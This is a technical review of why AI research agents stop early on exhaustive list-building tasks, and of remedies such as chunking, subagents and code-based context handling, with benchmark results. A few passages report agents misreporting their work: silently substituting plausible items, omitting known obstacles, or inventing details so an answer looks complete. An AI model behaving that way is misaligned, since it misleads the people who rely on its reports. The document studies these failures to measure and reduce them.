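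F1 alone still gives an agent no reason to stop, because every additional correct item raises the score. Stopping is better only if further work has a drawback or a risk. Suppose an agent has half the list and can either submit it for an F1 of 0.67 or try for the whole list, scoring 1 if it succeeds and zero if it overflows its context window. Trying is better only if it succeeds more than two thirds of the time. Tongyi DeepResearch left 38% of questions unanswered. At that rate, an agent would average 0.62 even if it returned a perfect list every time it answered, so submitting half the list would be the better choice.

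Partial credit can also encourage persistence. In one DeepSearchQA task, agents had to find which major US airports improved their punctuality ranking. GPT-5 Pro found an Excel file that apparently had all the data, reported that it couldn't open the file, and stopped. The Gemini Deep Research Agent found the same data, continued with other sources, and got part of the answer. Gemini's partial answer earns credit under F1, but both responses fail under strict success.

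These calculations describe benchmark scores, which may differ from the rewards developers use in training. Partial credit could cause early stopping only if a model were trained on a similar score that also penalized long runs or failed attempts. None of the studies here tests this by training copies of a model with different rewards, so the incentive argument remains an inference.

The evidence on training is indirect. MiroThinker-30B rarely stopped early, possibly because it was trained for research tasks, but it differs from GPT-5-mini in many other ways. *How Do LLMs Fail In Agentic Scenarios?* (Roig, 2025) offers a closer comparison between DeepSeek V3.1 and the original DeepSeek V3, which have the same architecture. V3.1 scored higher on a set of office-type tasks with files and databases, and Roig attributes the improvement to reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards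 successful behaviour. Training can evidently make an agent more reliable, but Roig doesn't measure whether it made V3.1 search longer.

Roig also read 900 runs by three models and found that the models sometimes replaced something missing with a plausible alternative instead of reporting that it wasn't there. This fits the idea that models favour answers that look finished, though it doesn't show where the tendency comes from. Yu and colleagues suggest using their error categories to discourage early stopping during training, but they haven't tried it.

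### Does it help to ask for an exhaustive list?

Asking for completeness is not enough. Wong and colleagues prompted each agent to reassess what was missing and call its tools again "until all necessary data is obtained". The questions also asked for complete sets, such as "every single concert" on Taylor Swift's tours. The agents still opened only a few pages.

The instruction may still have had an effect. The researchers didn't run the same tasks without it, and the agents might have opened even fewer pages if they had. Measuring the effect would require running the same agent on the same tasks with and without the instruction, then comparing recall and precision. Precision matters because an agent told to be exhaustive might add doubtful items.

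Telling an agent to be exhaustive also doesn't help it recognize what it is missing. In the reservation experiment by Zhao and colleagues, including a total in the search result was enough to make the newest models look for the second record. Specific information about what remains may therefore work better than a general request for completeness.

Other instructions can work against the instruction to be complete, such as InfoSeeker's rules against refusing or asking questions. How much those rules contributed to the short AMD table is unknown.

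### Finding the cause in a log

A log of an agent's calls, tool results and written reasoning can rule out some explanations:

| Evidence in the log | Likely explanation | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| A call failed because it was too long | The data didn't fit | Whether the missing items were in that call |
| The source showed a total or a next page, but the agent didn't request more | The agent overlooked the rest or chose to leave it | Whether its reasoning mentions the total |
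| Nothing indicated further items, and the agent called the list complete | The agent wrongly concluded that it had finished | Whether a different search finds more |
| The agent had unused steps and tokens, and wrote that it would give examples | It judged further work not worth the effort | Whether a prompt allowed or encouraged this |
| The agent cited a rule against refusing or asking questions | Other instructions favoured a sample | Whether it continues without the rule |

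Unused budget alone is weak evidence that an agent stopped too soon, because an agent that has found everything should also stop early. It is stronger evidence when the log also shows unread pages or the user knows of missing items. Training leaves no distinct trace in a single log, so researchers have to compare models to study its effect.

It also helps to identify the step at which each missing item was lost. *Where Knowledge and Authority Sit Changes What an Agent Benchmark Can Resolve* (2026) classifies failed runs by the events in their logs, with labels that include "never requested", "requested but not obtained" and "obtained but not delivered". If the answer omits a bridge listed on the second page of a register, the agent may never have requested that page, may have requested it and received an error, or may have read it and left the bridge out. An earlier classification grouped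 all of these as premature termination, although each needs a different fix.

Such labels identify where a run stopped but not why. For example, *iOSWorld* (2026), a test of agents that operate a phone, counts a failed run that ends before the 50-step limit as a "premature stop" if it scores at least 0.67 and as "gave up" if it scores lower. GPT-5.4 stopped after eight steps without pressing the final button to book a ride, and its score of 0.80 made this a premature stop. A Claude Opus model abandoned a planning task after 44 steps with a score of 0.65, so its run counts as "gave up". With a score 0.02 higher, the run would have counted as a premature stop even if the agent had stopped for the same reason.

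An agent's own account of why it stopped isn't conclusive either, as the *CAVEAT* runs show. Repeating the run several times with one thing changed is more reliable. For example, if the agent completes the list only when it knows how many items exist, it had probably misjudged its progress.

### Does the agent disclose the gap?

An agent that stops early may still report the gap, but only if it has noticed it. GPT-5 Pro gave up on the airport task but said that it couldn't open the file. The *SciExplore* agent wrongly concluded that no evidence existed and reported that conclusion.

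A newer model is not necessarily more open about what it couldn't do. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reported that in two tests the new models failed more often than GPT-6 Astra to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. The system card's overview, reproduced in Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), refers to "known obstacles", so the models were aware of them. On most other alignment tests, the new models did about as well as GPT-6 Astra.

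OpenAI also found that adding instructions to Codex, its coding agent, substantially reduced these omissions. This is better evidence that prompting helps than any available for exhaustive lists, but it concerns how models report obstacles, not how thoroughly they search. An instruction to name every source the agent couldn't open or didn't finish might lead it to disclose some gaps it would otherwise leave unmentioned. It wouldn't help with the 87 pages of products that an agent never looked at because it treated its search as sufficient.

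## Does splitting the work into chunks and separate contexts help?

If the material is too long for one context window, an agent can divide it among several calls. Each call then reads less text, so context rot should do less damage. In tests, systems that divide the work usually produce fuller tables than a single agent does, but most of their tables are still incomplete. They also tend to search much more, so it is hard to tell how much of the improvement comes from dividing the work.

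### Chunked processing

The harness first splits the data into chunks that each fit in one model call. A model reads each chunk and extracts a record for every item that qualifies, using the same fields each time. The harness then joins the records by a key, a field or combination of fields that identifies an item, so facts about one item from different chunks end up in the same row. Finally, it removes duplicates.

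The number of calls is:

k = ⌈total tokens ÷ usable tokens per call⌉

The brackets mean rounding up. The usable tokens are those left in the context window after the instructions, reasoning and output. A developer may choose a much smaller chunk, because accuracy often falls long before the window is full.

Take the task with 533 Taylor Swift concerts. Suppose the relevant pages come to 1.2 million tokens, too many for a one-million-token window, and the harness uses 40,000-token chunks:

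k = ⌈1,200,000 ÷ 40,000⌉ = 30 calls

If each table row takes 40 tokens, the 533 rows to merge total 21,320 tokens, less than 2% of the input text. An average chunk yields about 18 concerts, or about 710 tokens of output.

Unlike a top-k search, this procedure reads every chunk. It also gives the agent a clear stopping point, because the harness can check for all 30 results and repeat any call that fails. Without that check, a 1% chance of failure per call would leave a 26% chance of losing at least one chunk. But chunking only covers the pages the agent has collected. If the agent never found the page for one tour, the merged table will lack that tour.

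Smaller chunks should reduce omissions within each call, but they require more calls. In the counting experiment by Shan and colleagues, one small model's results implied that it missed about 0.7% of records in 1,000-token passages and 7% in 20,000-token passages. At those rates, it would miss about four of the 533 concerts with 1,000-token chunks, which would take 1,200 calls, and 37 with 20,000-token chunks, which would take 60. A stronger model would have different rates, so a developer has to measure them before choosing a chunk size.

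### Records at the edge of a chunk

Splitting text at a fixed number of tokens can cut a record in two, leaving, for example, a concert's date at the end of one chunk and its venue at the start of the next. Neither chunk contains the whole record, so the model may leave it out of both results. The harness can avoid this by splitting between pages, sections or table rows.

If the text has no clear boundaries, the chunks can overlap. With T tokens in total, chunks of c tokens and an overlap of o tokens, the number of calls becomes:

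k = ⌈(T − o) ÷ (c − o)⌉

Overlapping the chunks by 1,000 tokens raises the number of calls in the example from 30 to 31. Any record of up to 1,000 tokens then appears whole in at least one chunk. Some records appear in two chunks, and the harness removes the duplicates when it merges the results.

An overlap doesn't help if a record depends on text much further back. For example, a long table may give the tour name and column labels only at the top. A call that receives rows from the middle then has dates and cities but no tour name. The harness can prevent this by repeating the heading and column labels at the start of each chunk.

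### Joining records instead of summarizing them

The choice of key affects how many rows remain after the merge. Wong and colleagues match rows in the concert table by date alone. An agent that merged rows this way would lose a concert if an artist gave two on the same day. Adding the venue to the key would keep both, but might leave a duplicate if one page used a venue's old name and another used its new one.

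The merge also has to combine the records themselves rather than summaries of them. Having each call return a summary and a model combine the 30 summaries is a reasonable way to write a report. For a list, though, summarizing can drop items, just as compaction can, and the model that combines the summaries can't restore them.

Code can join the records without rereading the sources. If the calls return 560 records and 27 are duplicates, the merged table must have 533 rows, and any other number means there is an error. A model that copies out the table from the partial lists might skip rows, even though 533 rows at 40 tokens each take 21,320 tokens, which fit easily in its context window. A list of 20,000 items would take 800,000 tokens at the same rate, so a model would struggle to merge it in one call.

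### Context isolation in InfoSeeker

Chunking suits data that the harness already has. If an agent still has to find the data, it can give a subtask, such as searching for one tour's concerts, to a subagent with its own context.

InfoSeeker, Lee and colleagues' system from the AMD case, splits the work across three levels. Workers keep their full tool results, managers combine the workers' findings, and the host receives only one reply per step.

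The host's context therefore grows with the number of steps and the length of the replies, regardless of how long the source pages are. On the English WideSearch tasks, InfoSeeker averaged 3.2 steps with 43.8 worker tool calls per step, so the raw results of about 140 tool calls per task never reach the host.

Lee and colleagues show how this works with a request for all the restaurants in Paris that had three Michelin stars at the end of 2024. The host first asked for a list, and the search manager sent one worker to the Michelin Guide and another to Wikipedia. The host then asked for each restaurant's cuisine and address. The manager created ten subtasks, one per restaurant, and the final table had ten rows. A restaurant missing from both lists would have been left out of the table, because no worker would have been assigned to it.

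### InfoSeeker against a single agent

To measure the effect of this design, Lee and colleagues gave the same tools to single agents built on InfoSeeker's two models. These are the results for the English tasks:

| System | Strict success | Row F1 | Item F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini alone | 4.00% | 22.10% | 33.28% |
| GPT-5.1 alone | 6.00% | 31.85% | 35.74% |
| InfoSeeker, with both models | 12.50% | 50.13% | 75.21% |

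InfoSeeker completed twice as many tables as GPT-5.1 alone, even though the weaker GPT-5-mini used more than 80% of InfoSeeker's tokens. In the paper's detailed results, InfoSeeker's success rate is 12.50% on the English tasks and 4.25% on the Chinese tasks, but the abstract gives the mean of the two, 8.4%, as the English rate.

The 39-point difference in item F1 probably overstates the benefit. On the same English tasks, Wong and colleagues' single agents scored between 48.6% and 62.0% with older models, while GPT-5.1 alone scored 35.7%, so something in the setup may have lowered its score. Its item F1 was also barely higher than its row F1, which is unusual because one wrong cell makes the whole row count as wrong. This could happen if many runs scored zero, for example because they returned no valid table, while the others were fairly accurate. Lee and colleagues don't report how many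 runs failed this way.

In Wong and colleagues' tests, o3 with subagents had an item F1 of 64.3% and completed 7.5% of the English tables (strict success). InfoSeeker scored 11 points higher on item F1 and five points higher on strict success, but the models differ, which weakens the comparison.

### Seven models with and without subagents

Wong and colleagues ran each of their seven models alone and with subagents. In the second setup, a main agent divided the request, subagents worked on the parts in parallel, and the main agent combined their results. They kept the design simple and didn't prescribe how finely to divide the task. The table shows averages over all 200 tasks, first for each model alone and then with subagents.

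| Model | Item F1 | Strict success | Searches | Pages opened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2 | 54.4% → 61.2% | 1.1% → 3.0% | 10.8 → 28.8 | 2.2 → 8.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 51.0% → 57.4% | 1.5% → 2.0% | 7.5 → 20.7 | 1.6 → 4.7 |
| Doubao-Seed-1.6, with reasoning | 48.3% → 54.6% | 2.6% → 2.5% | 22.1 → 52.3 | 1.1 → 6.4 |
| OpenAI o3 | 52.6% → 57.3% | 4.5% → 5.1% | 13.3 → 26.7 | 5.8 → 16.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 57.9% → 62.2% | 2.3% → 3.6% | 8.2 → 27.6 | 3.4 → 11.6 |
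| Doubao-Seed-1.6, without reasoning | 49.0% → 52.8% | 1.0% → 2.1% | 8.0 → 14.8 | 1.8 → 5.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 41.3% → 44.3% | 0.4% → 0.8% | 2.9 → 11.8 | 1.4 → 7.0 |

Item F1 rose by 3.0 to 6.8 points for every model. Six of the seven also completed more tables, but none gained more than two points in strict success.

The systems with subagents ran about two to four times as many searches and opened roughly three to six times as many pages, so the gain could come from reading more, from reading in separate contexts, or from both. A fairer comparison would give a single agent the same number of searches and pages, but Wong and colleagues didn't test that.

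The results suggest that the number of searches alone doesn't explain the gain. With subagents but no reasoning, Doubao ran 15 searches and had an item F1 of 52.8%. With reasoning but no subagents, it ran 22 searches and scored 48.3%. However, the version with subagents opened about five pages per task, compared with about one for the version without them.

Agents working alone often stop after a few pages. If ten subagents each stop after a few pages on different parts of the task, together they read far more. This extra reading is useful to a user who wants a complete list, whatever caused it.

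### A-MapReduce: one search task per row

*A-MapReduce* takes its name from MapReduce, a method for processing large data sets on many computers and combining the partial results. A manager agent first finds the items and writes them into a task matrix, where each row holds what the agent already knows about one item, such as its name and year. The manager also writes a search instruction with blanks. Filling the blanks from each row produces one search task per item.

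The manager splits n tasks into batches of up to b and gives each batch to a separate subagent, for a total of ⌈n ÷ b⌉ subagents. It then merges their partial tables, checks the result against the columns the user asked for, and runs a repair round if something is missing.

*A-MapReduce* compares the system with two other agent frameworks on WideSearch, using GPT-5-mini in all three. The full version of the system also keeps a memory of hints from earlier tasks and updates it based on how well those tasks went.

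| System | Item F1 | Row F1 | Strict success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smolagents | 51.3% | 23.0% | 4.0% |
| Flash-Searcher | 55.0% | 34.4% | 6.4% |
| A-MapReduce without memory | 64.6% | 41.6% | Not reported |
| A-MapReduce with memory | 67.8% | 45.2% | 7.5% |

The systems use the same model, so the differences must come from how they use it. Most of A-MapReduce's advantage remains without the memory. Its item F1 is almost 13 points above Flash-Searcher's, but it completes only about one more table in a hundred.

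In a separate test, removing the choice of batches lowered row F1 by 6.3 points. Removing the task matrix and the instruction template lowered it by 5.8 points and raised the average cost from $0.60 to $1.08 per task. An explicit list of what to look up apparently reduces the number of searches as well as the number of lost rows.

One task was to list the ten richest people in the *Forbes* ranking for each year from 2019 to 2024, a table of 60 rows. An ordinary multi-agent system worked through the years in order, gradually overwrote its earlier evidence and returned an invalid table. A-MapReduce without memory used 60 subagents, one per row, and reached an item F1 of 0.76 in 39 minutes for $1.56. With memory, it grouped the rows by year, used six subagents and reached 0.79 in 32 minutes for $1.20. One source can cover all ten people in a year's ranking, so using a separate subagent for each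 person mostly repeats the same searches.

### WideSeek-R1: training a model to divide the work

The systems so far use general models not trained for this kind of teamwork. In *WideSeek-R1*, Xu, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained a small, four-billion-parameter model to act as both lead agent and subagent. The lead agent can only start subagents, running up to ten at once for up to ten rounds. Each subagent can search and read page summaries in its own context.

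The researchers trained the agents with reinforcement learning on a set that included 20,000 table-filling tasks. The lead agent and all its subagents received the same reward, based mainly on whether the final answer was correct. The researchers adjusted the calculation so that runs with many subagents didn't dominate the training. Otherwise, the lead agent might learn to start more and more subagents without improving its answer.

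Xu and colleagues trained a single agent from the same base model, with the same data and tools and up to 50 turns, for comparison:

| WideSearch result | Single agent | Lead agent with subagents |
|---|---|---|
| Item F1 | 28.1% | 40.0% |
| Row F1 | 6.5% | 15.3% |
| Strict success | 0.3% | 0.4% |

This comparison controls for the model and its training better than the InfoSeeker one does, although the subagents together could still take many more turns than the single agent. Splitting the work raised item F1 by almost 12 points, but strict success stayed near zero, probably because a model this small makes too many mistakes to get a whole table right.

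The untrained base model also improved with subagents, from 20.1% to 31.2%, so most of the benefit of dividing the work didn't require special training. But its score began to fall as the number of parallel subagents reached ten. Xu and colleagues think that conflicting replies overwhelmed the lead agent when it tried to combine them. The trained version kept improving up to ten subagents.

In another test, the trained model served as either the lead agent or the subagents, with the untrained model in the other role. Both setups raised item F1 by similar amounts, but row F1 and strict success were higher when the trained model served as the subagents. Getting whole rows right seems to depend heavily on the agents that read the sources.

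### Agent swarms in 2026

Some developers now build this kind of division into their models. According to Moonshot AI's page for *Kimi K2.5*, the model can create a swarm of up to 100 subagents, with up to 1,500 tool calls, without a predefined workflow. The swarm raised item F1 on WideSearch by about six points, a gain similar to those in Wong and colleagues' tests but from a much higher starting point. It also answered up to 4.5 times as fast as a single agent, according to the *Kimi K2.5* report.

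Web2BigTable, the system that nearly completed the AMD table, has the highest strict success rate. Huang and colleagues report that it completed 38.5% of the WideSearch tables, with a row F1 of 63.5% and an item F1 of 80.1%. Its workers share a document that lists every subtask and has a separate slot for each worker's results. Each worker can read the whole document but write only in its own slot, so it can find gaps or avoid repeating a search without overwriting another worker's rows.

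Part of this success may come from the practice queries, from which the system learned how to divide similar requests. When it failed, it did worse than one might expect. If 38.5% of its tables were perfect, the others averaged an item F1 of about 68%. In OpenRouter's tests, GPT-5.6 Sol completed only 21% of the tables, but its incomplete ones averaged about 80%. This difference would fit a system whose learned divisions work very well for some kinds of table and poorly for others.

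Subagents in *ArcticSwarm* (2026) also have a common board, but in "isolation mode" they post their findings without reading anyone else's. This prevents them from agreeing too early. For a list, independent searches may find items that a group following the same lead would miss, though they may also produce more duplicates.

Stronger models may need subagents less. *When Are Parallel Subagents Effective for Coding?* (2026) found only a small gain on randomly drawn programming tasks. On one hard task, rebuilding a database tool, GPT-5.6 Sol passed 47% of the hidden tests alone and 77% with subagents. The newer GPT-6.1 Sol passed 88% alone, and subagents added only two points. A single agent could get part of the gain by checking its own work or continuing in a fresh context, which supports the idea that context rot was part of the problem. These results may not apply to compiling lists, because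 a program's tests can reveal that something is missing and a web search usually can't.

### Subtasks that are still too large

A single worker can still exceed its input limit even with an isolated context, as happened in the AMD case. If the harness had counted the 299,751 tokens before the call, it could have split them into eight chunks of up to 40,000 tokens and extracted the processors from each.

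*WebSwarm* (Song, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar problem in systems that divide a task only once. If the answer requires going from years to brands, then to models and their attributes, dividing by year still leaves each subagent with a long search through brands, models and attributes, which puts it in much the same position as a single agent.

In WebSwarm, any subagent with a broad subtask can divide it again, and different subtasks can be handled with different methods. To fill in details about known items, WebSwarm splits the items among subagents. To find an unknown set of items, it has several subagents search different sources, then merges their results and checks the doubtful ones. WebSwarm outperformed single agents and other multi-agent systems on four benchmarks, including WideSearch.

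### Gaps between the parts

Splitting a request into subtasks can leave part of it out, as apparently happened with the server processors in the AMD case. Dividing by a range of values makes such gaps less likely. The concert task covers January 2010 to May 2025, so 16 subtasks, one per calendar year, would include every possible date exactly once. If the agent divides by tour instead, it first has to know all the tours, and forgetting one omits about 89 concerts on average.

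But the web may organize the information differently. If each tour has its own page, a tour that spans two years sends two subagents to the same page. Song and colleagues point out that such mismatches can cause repeated searches, missed items and difficult merges. WebSwarm therefore has an agent look at a few sources before dividing a broad task. If a handful of pages contain most of the information, it assigns subagents to those pages. Otherwise, it bases the division on what the agent found in the sources. An agent could combine the two ideas by dividing the concerts by tour and then checking the merged table for unexplained gaps between dates.

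### Items lost on the way back

A subagent can find every item and still return only some of them, particularly if it is told to keep its reply short. Lee and colleagues write that InfoSeeker passes "concise" results to the host, which saves context space but conflicts with a request for hundreds of rows. Wu and Gartner (2026) note in *Context Cartography*, a theoretical paper, that one agent's summary may omit distinctions that another agent needs. For example, a subagent might report "twelve mobile processors, all Zen 3" when the table needs twelve names and their clock speeds.

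Items may also disappear before the subagent writes its reply. ArcticSwarm truncates long tool results before summarizing them, so the summary can't include anything from the part that was cut.

There is little reason to compress most lists this much. The 533 concerts take about 21,000 tokens, which the lead agent can easily receive in full. Subagents can return complete rows without the page text.

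It also helps if subagents report when they find nothing. *AttriSwarm* (2026), a system that locates evidence in document pages, first removes duplicate pages using the harness rather than a model. It then gives each subagent a single page and a question, and the subagent returns either the location of the evidence or a statement that the page isn't relevant. If every page has a reply, the lead agent can distinguish a page with no relevant items from one that no subagent read.

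### When subagents make things worse

On LOCA-bench, subagents appear to have lowered performance overall. Zeng and colleagues ran Claude Opus 4.5 on the version with 128,000 tokens of data, first in a simple agent loop and then in Anthropic's Claude Agent framework, which offers subagents, compaction and other features. The success rate fell from 34.0% to 26.7%.

The reason seems to be visible in the logs. In tasks involving a course website, the main agent started many subagents to collect information about quizzes and assignments but didn't give them the tools to retrieve it. It had used much of its context by the time it started over and did the work itself. As the context continued to grow, the agent's work became less careful, and it eventually invented some details. This is arguably worse than leaving them out, because the result looks complete.

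The drop amounts to five or six of the 75 runs, so some of it could be chance. The framework also changed several things at once, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of subagents. Still, a lead agent or harness could catch this failure with little extra work by testing one subagent before starting the rest. Likewise, when WebSwarm has many similar subtasks, it runs a few first and passes on which searches and sources worked.

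### Cost and time

Separate contexts can reduce the amount of text a model has to process. Suppose a single agent read the 30 concert chunks one after another and kept them all in its history, in a window large enough to hold them. Its first call would have 40,000 tokens of page text, its second 80,000, and its last 1.2 million:

40,000 × (1 + 2 + … + 30) = 18.6 million tokens

Thirty separate calls would process 1.2 million tokens, plus the instructions for each call. Caching narrows the price difference, but separate contexts are not inherently expensive.

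Systems with subagents often cost more because they do more work. InfoSeeker cost about $2 per English WideSearch task. Kimi's *Agent Swarm* help page, which covers the K3 version, warns that swarm tasks use "significantly more credits" than standard agent tasks.

The time saved depends on how evenly the agent divides the work, since a step isn't finished until its slowest subtask is. On 20 English tasks, InfoSeeker took 911 seconds on average with one worker and 162 seconds with 17, less than a sixfold speedup. *SwarmBench* (2026) found that the time a system saved depended more on whether the main agent avoided unnecessary waiting and repeated work than on how many subagents ran at once.

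## Does keeping the data outside the context window help?

A subagent keeps its tool results out of the lead agent's context, but it still has to fit them into its own. An agent can instead leave the data in a file, a database or a program variable, and have the model write code to process it there. In tests, this usually gives better answers than having the model read everything directly, and sometimes costs less. It works best when code alone can pick out the right items. When a model has to judge each item, the quality of the answer depends heavily on whether the agent has every item judged or takes a shortcut.

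### What the model sees

*PRO-LONG* (2026), a paper on agents that play long games, distinguishes the information in an agent's context window at a given call from external memory, which the agent can reach only through tools. External memory can be far larger than any context window.

Suppose a road agency's database has a record for each of the 400 bridges, including the opening year. To list those from the 1960s, the agent could write a program like this:

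```
records = {}
cursor = None
while True:
    page = fetch_page(cursor)      # retries, then stops with an error
    for bridge in page.items:
        records[bridge.id] = bridge
    cursor = page.next_cursor
    if cursor is None:
        break

selected = [b for b in records.values() if 1960 <= b.year <= 1969]
save_csv(selected, "bridges.csv")
print(len(records), len(selected), selected[:3])
```

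The model receives only what the last line prints: the number of records, the number selected and three examples. That takes perhaps 200 tokens, whether the database has 400 bridges or 400,000. The program writes the list to a file, so it can also exceed the model's output limit.

The loop ends when the source has no more pages, so the model doesn't have to decide when to stop. Storing each record under its ID removes duplicates. If a page fails to load, the program must retry or report the error, because skipping the page would leave a gap that nobody could see in the finished file.

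A similar program might have completed the AMD table by extracting the processors from the scraped pages without putting the pages' full text into a model call.

### Programmatic tool calling on LOCA-bench

With ordinary tool calls, every page of results passes through the model's context. Programmatic tool calling lets the model write code that calls the tools and returns only the processed result.

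Zeng and colleagues compared it with five other ways of managing the context, using the LOCA-bench tasks with 128,000 tokens of data. Besides compaction, they tried deleting old tool results and deleting old reasoning. They also tried context awareness, which tells the model after each tool call how much room it has left, and a memory tool, which lets it save notes in files and read them later. The table gives the share of tasks completed:

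| Method | GPT-5.2 | Gemini 3 Flash | DeepSeek-V3.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 38.7% | 21.3% | 10.7% |
| Deleting old tool results | 40.0% | 24.0% | 12.0% |
| Deleting old reasoning | 37.3% | 28.0% | 12.0% |
| Compaction | 36.0% | 24.0% | 13.3% |
| Context awareness | 41.3% | 33.3% | 4.0% |
| Memory tool | 44.0% | 30.7% | 8.0% |
| Programmatic tool calling | 49.3% | 30.7% | 24.0% |

Each figure comes from 75 runs, so a single run changes it by 1.3 points, and many of the smaller differences could be due to chance. Programmatic tool calling is the only method that raised all three success rates by more than nine points. It also shortened the runs, from an average of 141,000 tokens to 102,000 for GPT-5.2 and from 191,000 to 103,000 for DeepSeek-V3.2.

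Claude Opus 4.5 improved too, from 34.0% to 40.0% with the researchers' own version of programmatic tool calling and to 49.3% with Anthropic's. Zeng and colleagues suspect that Anthropic's version is closer to the setup in which the company trained Claude.

Compaction and deletion may have done little partly because of the token thresholds that triggered them. For GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash, the harness applied them only when a run passed 200,000 tokens. The models' average runs were well short of that, so in many runs these methods probably never took effect. For DeepSeek-V3.2, the threshold was 100,000 tokens. Compaction let its runs continue to an average of almost 1.5 million tokens, but the model completed only two more tasks.

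The memory tool helped GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash, but DeepSeek-V3.2 did slightly worse with it. A memory file contains only what the model wrote down, so it leaves out any item the model missed. A program that goes through all the records doesn't have this weakness.

In one task, an agent had to find every product in an online shop whose stock was below its safety threshold. The model wrote a program that requested products 100 at a time until it reached the last page, then compared each product's stock with its threshold. By contrast, the agent that looked at 100 products and concluded that the shop had nothing suitable decided for itself when to stop. Zeng and colleagues don't report how much of the overall gain came from loops like this program's.

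These models date from late 2025. The newer system in *Context as an Environment* also manages its context with code and scores far higher, but it uses a much stronger model, so the improvement can't be attributed to the code alone.

### Code that selects and models that judge

The shop task suits code because the stock and the threshold are both fields in the data. Code can select bridges by opening year just as exactly if the database has a field for it. But if the dates appear only in articles, a program that searches for "196" followed by a digit will also find bridges that closed in 1965 or whose construction began in 1969. Picking out the opening dates requires reading the sentences they appear in.

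An agent can combine the two. A model reads each article once and records the opening year in a field, and code can then filter, sort and count. The model still has to read all 400 articles, which come to two million tokens, so external storage doesn't reduce the reading here. It does allow each call to be short, and it preserves the result of each call for later steps.

Agents don't always read the data they are given as files. In *Coding Agents are Effective Long-Context Processors*, Cao, Yin and colleagues (2026) gave Codex the OOLONG texts as files. One question was which user had the most contradictions among 1,772 unlabeled pairs of sentences. Codex, running on GPT-5, wrote a program that counted a pair as a contradiction if the second sentence contained a word such as "no", "not" or "never". Codex then looked at the results and added rules for phrases such as "only one".

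The program checked all 1,772 pairs, but a rule like this would miss contradictions that don't use the words it looks for, such as "A man is asleep" and "A man is running". An agent can therefore go through every record and still return an incomplete list.

### Recursive language models

Zhang, Kraska and Khattab (2026), in *Recursive Language Models*, describe a method that lets code call a model on each piece of the data. It works as follows:

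1. The harness stores the whole prompt, including the data, as a variable in a Python session.
2. The model receives a short description of the variable, such as its length and its first few characters, and instructions for using it.
3. The model writes code to inspect the data, for example by printing some lines or searching for a keyword. The harness runs the code and returns a shortened version of anything it prints.
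4. The code can also send pieces of the data to a model, in a loop if necessary, and store the replies in other variables.
5. The model continues until it has an answer. It can write the answer itself or name a variable, in which case the harness returns the variable's contents.

"Recursive" refers to the fourth step, in which a language model calls a language model. In the main tests, the pieces went to ordinary language models that couldn't make further calls.

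A lead agent with ordinary subagents has to write out each assignment, which limits how many it can start, but a short loop in code can start a call for each of a thousand lines. Similarly, returning a variable removes the limit on the answer's length.

Zhang and colleagues created OOLONG-Pairs, a harder version of the OOLONG tasks for which keeping the data outside the context window matters a great deal. The texts consist of general-knowledge questions, each with a user ID. A typical task is to list all pairs of users who have both asked at least one question about an abbreviation or an abstract concept. The model must classify every question, and the number of pairs grows roughly with the square of the number of users.

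In one run with Qwen3-Coder, the text had 787 questions. The code sent them out for classification in batches of about 100, found 131 users who qualified, and combined them into 8,515 pairs in two milliseconds. At ten tokens per pair, a model would need about 85,000 tokens to write that list itself. Missing some users during classification removes a larger share of the pairs. If the model had found only 118 of the 131 users (90%), the list would have had 6,903 pairs (81%).

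### Results and ablations

The table shows the results for GPT-5, which used the smaller GPT-5-mini for calls on pieces of the text. The OOLONG texts were about 131,000 tokens long and the OOLONG-Pairs texts about 32,000.

| Method | OOLONG score | Cost per task | OOLONG-Pairs F1 | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct reading | 44.0% | $0.14 | 0.1% or less | $0.16 |
| Compaction | 46.0% | $0.13 | 0.1% or less | $0.13 |
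| Text in the window, with code and model calls | 40.0% | $0.85 | 28.4% | $1.11 |
| Text in a variable, with code only | 36.0% | $0.37 | 43.9% | $0.69 |
| Recursive language model | 56.5% | $0.43 | 58.0% | $0.33 |

On OOLONG-Pairs, GPT-5's F1 was under 0.1% when it read the text directly, although the text filled only about an eighth of its context window. The recursive version reached 58%.

The third and fourth rows are ablations, tests that remove one part of a system to measure its contribution. With the text in a variable but no model calls on pieces of it, the system kept about three quarters of its score on OOLONG-Pairs. On OOLONG, where the answers are short, the same version did worse than direct reading. Zhang and colleagues observed that without model calls, the system had to classify entries by keywords. Code therefore seems to help most with building a long answer, while model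 calls seem to help most with judging the entries. Leaving the text in the window lowered both scores, even with code and model calls available.

There were only 50 OOLONG tasks, so the 12.5-point advantage over direct reading could be partly chance. OOLONG-Pairs had only 20 tasks, but the rise from almost zero to 58% is too large to be explained by chance.

Across several benchmarks, the median recursive run with GPT-5 cost less than the median direct call, but a few recursive runs cost far more than any direct call. Recursive runs could also be slow because the researchers' software made its model calls one at a time. Direct reading did slightly better on the shortest texts, and the recursive version was consistently ahead only above about 16,000 tokens.

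The models also used the method very differently. On one simple task, Qwen3-Coder made hundreds to thousands of calls, while GPT-5 made about ten. The researchers added a warning to Qwen3-Coder's prompt not to make too many calls.

### Later tests

*Decentralized Multi-Agent Systems with Shared Context* (2026) reports almost the same result for the recursive method with GPT-5 on OOLONG, 56.0% at $0.43 per task. It also reports that the method is less suited to questions that require combining several prose documents.

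Cao and colleagues used a broader sample of about 200 synthetic OOLONG questions, with texts averaging 536,000 tokens. Lumer, Paul and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive Agent Harnesses*, then tested their own system on the same sample. In it, a lead agent writes a script that starts many subagents in parallel, each with its own files, tools and context. All the results below are for GPT-5:

| Method | OOLONG score | Cost per question |
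|---|---|---|
| Reading the ten best-matching chunks | 45.5% | $0.05 |
| Direct reading, in several parts if the text is long | 59.2% | $1.42 |
| Recursive language model | 64.4% | $0.92 |
| Codex, with the text in a file | 71.8% | $0.19 |
| Subagents started by a script | 81.4% | Not measured |

The recursive method beats direct reading by only about five points here. The direct approach was effectively chunked processing, since it split texts of more than 200,000 tokens into overlapping parts and had GPT-5 combine the answers. On the *Critical Role* transcripts, the two methods scored almost the same, at 23.1% and 22.5%, while Codex scored 33.7%.

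Codex may have done so well with keyword rules because the broader sample includes OOLONG collections that suit such rules better than the only one used in the original study of recursive language models. In that collection, the model has to classify questions by the kind of answer they need. Of the methods in the table with a known cost, only reading the ten best-matching chunks was cheaper than Codex.

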